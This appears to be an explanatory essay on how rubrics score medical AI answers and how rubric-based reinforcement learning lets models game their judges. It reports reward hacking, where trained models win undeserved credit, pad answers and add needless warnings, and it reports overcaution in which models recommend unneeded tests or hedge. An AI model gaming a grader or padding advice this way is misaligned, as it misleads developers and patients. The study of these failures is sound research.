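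For AI evaluation, it matters who gives the overall mark. Regehr and colleagues recommend global ratings by experts, and their raters were qualified surgeons. Model judges have not been shown to tell good omissions from bad ones as well as such experts, and Fox and colleagues' experiments with clinical notes suggest that model judges often miss omissions altogether.

### Shorter checklists

An examiner can also keep the checklist but remove the items that reward only thoroughness. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) tested this with six simulated cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that helped decide between the competing diagnoses, and the researchers compared 155 fourth-year medical students' scores on the full lists with their scores on the shorter ones.

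The short lists did better on most measures. The actors recorded students' actions more accurately with them (kappa 0.84 against 0.75), and each item distinguished strong students from weak ones better. The two lists were about equally difficult. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so those points add noise to a score that should reflect clinical reasoning.

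A shorter rubric can therefore be both easier to mark and more valid. But every candidate was a student, so the experiment can't show whether experienced doctors would have outscored students on the short lists. Removing a needless question from the list also means only that asking it is no longer rewarded. A candidate who asks it anyway loses time but no marks.

### Writing restraint into an AI rubric

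Examination candidates at least have a reason to be selective, because their time is limited and each needless question takes the place of a useful one. A language model can easily add another sentence, so the problem is probably worse in AI rubrics. Rubric authors can deduct points for a specific excess, such as a needless test, or for burying the main advice, and they can also limit length.

Suppose a healthy 35-year-old asks a chatbot whether they need an MRI scan for back pain that started when they moved house four days ago. They have no other symptoms. A good reply can be short. It tells them they don't need a scan now because this kind of pain usually improves within weeks, advises them to keep moving, and names the symptoms that call for urgent care, such as numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine. A longer reply gives the same advice, but only after four paragraphs on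 the spine and the possible causes of the pain. It also suggests painkillers and recommends an X-ray and blood tests "to be safe".

The table scores both replies, first with five presence criteria and then with two absence criteria added.

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the patient doesn't need an MRI scan now | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Advises the patient to keep moving | +4 | 4 | 4 |
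| Names symptoms that call for urgent care | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains the likely causes | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests pain relief | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score, presence criteria only** | | **16 ÷ 20 = 0.80** | **20 ÷ 20 = 1.00** |
| Recommends a test the patient doesn't need | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Puts the answer to the patient's question after other material | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Score with absence criteria** | | **16 ÷ 20 = 0.80** | **12 ÷ 20 = 0.60** |

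The absence criteria put the short reply ahead of the long one, but only by lowering the long reply's score. The short reply stays at 0.80 because it earns no points for leaving things out and still misses the 4 points for information the patient didn't ask for.

The author could instead award points for avoiding each fault, 5 for recommending no needless test and 3 for putting the answer first. The short reply would then score 24 ÷ 28 = 0.86 and the long one 20 ÷ 28 = 0.71. But a judge could also reasonably give a blank reply 8 ÷ 28 = 0.29, since it recommends no tests and puts nothing ahead of the answer.

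Neither version penalizes unnecessary advice that the author didn't foresee. A third reply might begin with the right answer, meet all five presence criteria, recommend no tests, and then advise a new mattress, a vitamin supplement and weekly visits to a chiropractor. It would still score 1.00. The author can add a criterion against needless purchases, but that wouldn't catch a reply that needlessly suggests two weeks off work.

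A broader criterion, such as "recommends anything the patient doesn't need", would cover all these cases. But the grader would then need clinical judgment to know that this patient doesn't need an X-ray. The narrow criterion had that judgment built in, so the grader only had to check whether the reply recommended an X-ray.

The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for recommending a test if the patient needs it and takes off 5 if the patient doesn't. On average, a model gains points by recommending the test whenever the chance that the patient needs it is above 5 ÷ 13, or about 38%. Without the penalty, it gains by recommending any test that might be useful. But 38% is far too high a threshold for a possible heart attack, which doctors test for at much lower odds. A penalty that works well for back pain could therefore be dangerous for chest pain, so the rubric's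 author has to set it case by case.

Of these remedies, only a length limit catches unnecessary text that the rubric's writer didn't foresee, because the judge doesn't have to know what the extra text says. A physician can also set the limit to suit each question, whereas OpenAI's length adjustment uses one rate for a whole benchmark. But "Get an X-ray and blood tests to be safe" takes only nine words, so a model could stay under the limit by keeping that sentence and cutting the explanation of why most back pain needs no scan.

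### Do AI models recommend too much?

Restraint matters more if models tend to recommend unnecessary care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on three decisions: whether a patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the average physician, at 91.7% against 90.5%. But most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and this tendency often grew when the researchers changed the patient's tone or gender in the description.

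The accuracy figures don't show this because they count a needless visit and a missed emergency as one mistake each. The comparison may favour the physicians because their own votes are probably included in the majority that defines the right answer. All five models are also fairly old, and their results differed. On the decision about managing at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unnecessary care than several of the others, but it did more harm in some versions of the cases.

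*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether simulated emergency patients could persuade models to provide unnecessary care. How often the models gave in differed by 16.8 percentage points between clinical situations. The researchers suggest that models resist better when the harm would be immediate than when it is uncertain and delayed, as with the radiation and incidental findings from needless imaging. Rubric authors may well share this weakness. A physician will readily write a criterion against a dangerous drug, but may not think to write one against a needless scan that would probably do no visible harm.

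Newer models seem to be better at advising against things. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, asked 35 models about 142 recommendations by the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades the evidence for screening and other preventive care. In 2025, the models' replies matched the panel's strongest recommendations in favour of a service 85% of the time, but its recommendations against a service only 62% of the time. In 2026, with a partly different set of models, the figures were 93% and 83%.

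A mismatch doesn't always mean that the model recommended too much, since many replies avoided a definite answer. A model classified 98% of the 2025 replies and 85% of the 2026 replies as equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for more information. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a letter grade on the panel's own scale instead of advice, the best model of 2026 matched the panel 94% of the time, compared with 88% when it gave advice. The models could evidently answer more accurately than their hedged replies showed. No human checked the classifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

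Smaller tests have found similar behavior. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) describes a trial with a hospital's cancer specialists in which the small model gpt-oss-20b proposed a PET-CT scan for several patients and never recommended palliative treatment, suggesting more investigation instead. Choosing palliative care can be an important act of restraint in cancer medicine, and a rubric that lists possible scans and treatments could miss it.

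Over-testing is probably a common tendency in general chatbots rather than a fixed property of AI systems. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites reports that models consider cost more than physicians do when choosing tests, and an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" that was more accurate at lower cost.

### Measuring excess without foreseeing it

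An evaluator can score restraint directly when it has a complete list of what a patient should receive. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) compared the medicines that models recommended with those in hospital records. GPT-4 scored highest among the language models, with an F1 of 0.35, while an older, specialised method reached 0.58. One version of LLaMA recommended nearly every medicine available to it.

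A presence-only rubric would have given that model close to full marks, because its list included almost everything the patients had received. With F1, each unnecessary medicine lowers the score, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The method depends on the records being a good standard, and doctors sometimes overprescribe. It is also hard to apply to advice in prose, because no one can list every sentence that a good reply may contain.

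Another approach is to grade the whole plan by how seriously it departs from good care. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) builds 3,200 core scenarios from a clinical reference work. Its model judge compares each plan with reference criteria and gives it one of four marks, from "major deviation" to "adherent / acceptable". The judge can therefore give little weight to a trivial omission, which a checklist would record only as a missed item.

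The researchers also gave 200 scenarios to nine primary care physicians. When the physicians could consult AI recommendations, the share of their plans that earned the top mark rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, largely because the plans left out less. That may be an improvement in care, but Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from standard guidance, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes. They also cite earlier work in which models favoured more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, at considerably higher projected cost. Some of the omissions that the AI helped physicians fix could have been deliberate rather than careless. An evaluator would have to ask the physicians why they left something out, because a plan alone doesn't record the reason.

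## What happens when a model is trained to score well on a rubric?

A flaw in a rubric can go unnoticed while evaluators use it only to score finished answers, because the model that wrote them was not being trained on its scores. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a model judge scores each one against the rubric, and software uses those scores as rewards, adjusting the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge gives a medical answer points for a warning that the patient doesn't need, answers with that warning become more common, and after a few hundred rounds of training the model may add it to every answer.

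Many experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 16, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If the judge wrongly gives every answer in the group the same extra point, the error has no effect on training, but if it gives the point to only some of them, the model learns to repeat whatever misled the judge.

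Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + random error

Reward hacking can be defined as training that raises the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays level or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers use a substitute, usually the verdicts of stronger judges that were not used in the training.

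### The first gains

The first results were encouraging. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (July 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Stronger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against it. For comparison, the researchers also trained a version on ratings from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher than that version on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

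GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test answers, so some of the gain there may come from the trained model learning what that judge rewards. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a right answer, was much smaller.

The reference answers also accounted for some of the improvement. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations. The model scored 23.9% after training on plain ratings and 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. Training on rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written with them and 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. Writing criteria therefore seems to help, but mostly when the criteria contain facts from a good answer, as in Lin's exam experiment.

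*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in following everyday instructions. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and scored pairs of answers against it. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The model improved on all five benchmarks they tried. On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets, it rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on scores the same judge gave without a checklist lowered the original 78.1% to 76.1%.

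The same experiments gave an early sign of gaming, as the models in the first attempts sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist. Under this requirement, the answer must address the request directly, in a suitable tone and without excessive or off-topic information. This is a broad absence criterion, so it depends on how well the judge can recognise unnecessary material.

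### Credit for things the answer doesn't say

*Rubrics as Rewards* shares three authors with a later study that looked for failures in the method. In that study, from May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, with criteria from RubricHub. For each subject they ran the training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI.

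The researchers checked these judges against a reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions per subject that it had not trained on. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and calculated how many of those points were undeserved:

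share of wrong credits = points for newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ points for all newly credited criteria

Because all three panel models have to reject a credit before it counts as wrong, the figure is probably an underestimate.

| Subject | Weak judge: start of training | Weak judge: end of training | Strong judge: throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
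| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned points were for criteria that all three panel models marked as unmet. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no reason to stop. With the strong judge, the share of wrong credits did not grow, but it never fell to zero. Models two and almost five times as large (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points with the weak judge.

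HealthBench served as an outside check because its grader, GPT-4.1, had no role in the training or the panel. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. Further training lowered it to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain, though still above the starting score. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Checking the judges' agreement with experts, the usual test, would have given little warning. On answers that medical experts had marked, GPT-4o-mini reached a macro F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.802, yet GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training. The comparison is loose because the expert-marked answers came from other models and other rubrics. Still, it suggests that agreement with experts on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a judge will perform once a model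 is learning to satisfy it.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit and had language models describe and sort the reasons. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, a judge might pass "tells the patient to call an ambulance and not to drive" when the answer mentions only the ambulance. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say, or accepted a conclusion without the reason that the criterion required. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge checked the topic instead of the exact claim, so an answer that discussed heart attacks in general could earn the point for naming a particular symptom. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

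*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tested whether a judge's credit depends on the reply containing the required content. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

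Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers from training that a judge had credited with meeting a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything in each answer that the criterion required and left the general statements in place. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted general statements and kept the required content, and the two judges gave the credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively.

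Some credits may have survived because GPT-5.5 missed a trace of the required content, much as facts survived elsewhere in Fox and colleagues' clinical notes. Even so, 82.0% is very close to the control figure. A specific criterion helps a judge notice an omission, but a cheap judge may still think it sees what it was asked to look for when it isn't there. During training, an answer that omits the required advice can then score as high as one that includes it, so the model has no incentive to include it.

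Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one bias. Wang and colleagues therefore planted a single bias at a time. One judge scored the answer normally, and a second judge added a bonus when the answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the total score kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell.

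The model started exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. It started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced the two together. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The planted bonuses were probably larger than most real biases, so this experiment is better evidence of how a bias can damage a model than of how often it does.

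### When a better judge isn't enough

Wrong credits are the judge's errors, and a stronger judge makes fewer of them. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether training with a strong judge actually made the answers better. They had a panel of three frontier models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel first scored both answers with the rubric, then, without it, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave an overall rating.

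The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. On questions where a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric, the winners matched only 27.8% of the time. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, first on questions like those used in training and then on HealthBench.

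| Quality (1 to 7) | Training-type questions: untrained | Trained | HealthBench: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the answers more complete and worse in almost every other respect. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met 42.5% of presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its rate on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate for safety warnings rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, as we would expect if warnings are the easiest thing to add to a medical answer.

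Longer answers also contained more false statements. When the model met more presence criteria on a question, it tended to make more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims. They still matter, because one false statement about a drug can harm a patient even if the rest of the answer is true.

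Another of the researchers' measurements helps explain the length. When they gave the untrained model the medical rubrics and told it to follow them, its answers scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubrics it scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised that above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria, so its main problem was not knowing which of many reasonable points each rubric contained. An answer that covers more points is more likely to include the ones in the rubric. Training doesn't always lengthen answers, though, since the training in *Health-SCORE* shortened a medical model's answers.

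The reversal was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and more of the points depend on avoiding errors. Among the 718 questions with a clear winner by both methods, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 57% without the rubric. In both medicine and science, the overall rating fell more than twice as far with the weak judge as with the strong one. The trained model came closest to parity in the science run with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of the comparisons.

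### How strong is the evidence for the reversal?

The instructions for rubric-free judging may have made the reversal larger. They told the panel to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions amounted to a short general rubric that penalises the kind of answer the training produced. The panel might have judged the trained model more favourably if it had simply been asked to choose the better answer.

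The panel's preference for the untrained model's answers is still informative, because model judges often favour longer answers and here they favoured the shorter ones. All three panel models separately preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of the questions, and rated its factual correctness higher, which conciseness alone can't explain.

The reference judgments come from a panel of models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on single criteria, where it reached a macro F1 of about 0.8, but no physician compared whole answers. The panel models could share blind spots, and patients might value the extra completeness more than the panel did. The researchers also ran each setting only once because of computing costs, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. The decline appeared in all four main runs, however, so chance is unlikely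 to explain its direction.

They don't claim to have proved that the shortage of absence criteria caused the decline. To test that, someone would have to train models on the same questions with different proportions of absence criteria.

### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) argues that a fixed rubric lets a model learn one trick and collect points for it at every training step. A tidy bulleted summary, for example, might satisfy "well organised" on every question. The paper therefore proposes removing a random part of each rubric at every step, always keeping at least three criteria. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

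The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models on two other benchmarks, HealthBench Hard and ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and it scored the models on held-out criteria, which played no part in training. The table gives the scores of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

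| Criteria removed at each step | HealthBench Hard: best score | Late average | ResearchQA: best score | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

When the model was trained on the full rubric, its score on HealthBench Hard peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, the model's score fell by more than 21 points. By then, every answer to the science questions reached the length limit. Removing half the criteria slowed the decline, and it helped most with criteria that need substance, such as comparing methods or stating a limitation. On the medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria gave worse results than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

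Rubrics often contain several criteria that require the same thing, which weakens the method. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time, so the model can usually still earn points for meeting the requirement. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and removing each group together, which raises the chance of removing both to 50%. This added 0.8 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA at the largest size.

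The best scores were nearly the same with and without the remedy, so its benefit comes after the peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given 31.2 on HealthBench Hard and 67.5 on ResearchQA, both higher than the remedy's late-training averages. But a developer couldn't tell when to stop from the training judge's score.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal for this that doesn't need another model to judge the answers. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two likelihoods move closer together. In all four runs, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

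Nearly every result for the method comes from a single training run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the answers with rubrics, so the experiment shows that the method reduces undeserved credit for listed criteria, but not whether people or rubric-free judges would prefer the answers. The strong judge didn't solve that problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, and removing criteria at random adds no penalty for anything the rubric omits.

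### Checking that the content is there

*MetaRubric*, published in October 2026, changes how the judge gives credit. Instead of one verdict for each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1. They cover whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfied, contained, supported)

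In the stent example, the judge might give the reply 0.9 for satisfaction, but the reply never asks where the patient lives, so it would score 0 for containing that question and its credit would fall to 0. This relies on the judge noticing the missing question when asked about it separately, which fits Fox and colleagues' finding that narrow questions catch more omissions.

Fan and Yoon add a check that doesn't use the judge. Before training, they turn the facts behind each rubric into multiple-choice questions. A small model then answers those questions using only the trained model's answer, and its success adds to the reward. They also multiply the rubric score by (1 + Q) ÷ 2, where Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. For example, if heavy padding lowers Q to 0.2, a rubric score of 0.8 falls to 0.48. Between stages of training, they rewrite vague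 criteria and give more weight to the groups of criteria that the model fails most often.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 70.0% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 51.6% to 72.0% for a small Gemma model. These questions have an answer key, so the gains can't come from learning what a judge scores highly. The three models also gained 2.5 to 3.2 points on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard.

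Part of the gain may have little to do with rubrics. Fan and Yoon also tested three newer versions of the training method. With Qwen3-8B, one of them reached 76.6% on PubMedQA, 0.2 points below *MetaRubric*. With Qwen3-4B, another scored 13.3 on HealthBench Hard, against 13.0 for *MetaRubric*. Fan and Yoon ran each setting once, so differences this small could be chance.

The revised criteria don't seem to be better in themselves. A fresh Qwen3-4B trained on the final rubric, with no further revisions, scored 9.0 on HealthBench Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. Fan and Yoon think the benefit comes from changing the rubric as the model's mistakes change. *Rubric Armor*, which looks before training for bad answers that would score well, points out that a rubric revised during training can respond only to tricks the model has already learned.

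Of these remedies, the multiplier for relevance, coherence and concision comes closest to addressing the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because it penalises padding that no criterion mentions. But the HealthBench Hard result covers only the accuracy criteria, so it doesn't show whether the multiplier made the answers shorter or more relevant.

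## Can a sum of criteria show that the most important one was missed?

Hiding criteria, checking for required content and revising the rubric do not change the last step of scoring, in which software adds up the points. Suppose a parent writes only "My baby has a fever." Fever in the first three months of life can be a sign of a serious infection, so the most useful thing a chatbot can do is say which babies need emergency care now. The table shows scores for two answers, one that gives only this advice and one that gives everything else.

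| Criterion | Points | Only the emergency advice | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs emergency care now | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Asks how old the baby is | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises on feeding and fluids | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **10 ÷ 20 = 0.50** | **10 ÷ 20 = 0.50** |

The first answer could save the baby's life, while the second could leave the parent taking the baby's temperature at home. Additive scoring can reflect this priority only through the weights. The emergency advice must be worth more points than all the other criteria combined for every answer that includes it to outscore every answer that doesn't. Raising it to 12 points would put the first answer ahead, 0.55 to 0.45, but adding a 3-point criterion that only the second answer meets would reverse the order.

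*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* suggests testing a rubric by calculating the score of an answer that fails one essential requirement and meets all the others. In the fever example that answer keeps half the score, but in a real rubric it can keep far more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) prints parts of a rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing the urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and saying that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just mentioned, earns 8. An answer that omits the warning signs and meets every other criterion would score about 96%.

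### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. It then scored the model's answers on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were held out from training. These ask, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

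Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, including one against an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

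When comparing answers without a rubric, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the untrained model in 66% of the medical pairs where it gave a clear verdict, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal.

The direction of the change is better established than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians on the held-out criteria slightly less than physicians agree with one another (macro F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness also fell, but only from 78.0 to 69.8.

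### What an edit earns

The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The table also includes two other rewards that group the same criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
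| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a risky test the patient doesn't need | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, dropping the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording the answer did. A model that dropped the advice and named one extra item would get a higher reward. The needless test did not lower the reward because no criterion forbade it.

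The researchers explain the result by comparing how many points a criterion is worth with how hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink fluids may earn the same points, but a small model can nearly always add the reminder and often gets the decision wrong. Training for the highest expected score therefore favours the reminder.

### Grouping the criteria

Their remedy divides a rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if every criterion in it holds:

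score = (points of the groups in which every criterion holds) ÷ (points of all the groups)

The car accident rubric becomes four groups: recognition of an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected examinations and tests (36) and clear communication (20). A language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. For instance, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The model does this once per question, before training begins.

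Grouping changes what a single criterion is worth. If the criteria hold independently of one another, then

expected gain from meeting a criterion = (its group's points ÷ all points) × (probability that the rest of its group holds)

If a model meets each of three criteria in a group of four half the time, meeting the fourth adds, on average, only an eighth of the group's points. If the model always meets the other three, meeting the fourth earns all of them. The model therefore gains little from meeting easy criteria scattered across groups and a good deal from finishing a group.

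But strict groups can also lower the better answer's score. In the fever example, suppose the emergency advice and the question about age form one group worth 14 points, and the other two criteria form a group worth 6. The answer without the emergency advice drops from 0.50 to 0.30, as it should. The answer that gives only the emergency advice drops to 0 because it never asks how old the baby is.

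The table of edits shows another limit. Dropping the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points with the original criteria in groups and by 2.2 with the rewritten ones. The untrained model's answers had probably failed most groups before the edit, and an answer can't lose points for a group it has already failed.

### Changing only the arithmetic

To find out what caused the decline, the researchers trained further versions of the 4B model, each with one change to the reward.

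| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score from 1 to 10 for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
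| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered about 1 of the 28 points lost. Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered nearly 40%. The answers in these two versions were almost as long as those from the weighted sum, so length alone can't explain the difference.

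Length may still matter, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. One version of the weighted sum nearly matched the original appropriateness, scoring 49.3 with answers averaging 4,100 characters. A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model produced this result, but it also kept coverage down to 28.4. The researchers reasonably conclude that the penalty worked by stopping the model from learning, but nobody tested a model that learned freely and kept its answers to 3,000 characters.

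The failure of the heavier weights is striking because *Not All Criteria Matter* found that better weights help. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with weights based on importance improved its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 40.9% over the untrained model, compared with 14.1% for equal weights. But AlpacaEval consists of everyday instructions, and the researchers caution that a model may not know enough to weigh medical criteria.

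Tripling a weight may also be too small a change. Only 13.5% of the medical criteria counted as critical, and the researchers removed the points for formatting and duplicates. With both changes, four critical criteria in a rubric of 30 equal ones would carry about 12 of 32 points, so missing one of them would lower the score by 9%. The stated weights may also not match how much each criterion affects the total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. If it gives a good answer 0.9 and a bad one 0.1 on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion has four times as much influence on the total, even if both have the same weight.

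In medicine, the rewritten groups did no better than a single score for the whole list. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, and giving partial credit within groups made almost no difference. The researchers therefore don't claim that the all-or-nothing rule is the important part. The better rewards are alike in that none gives a criterion its own points.

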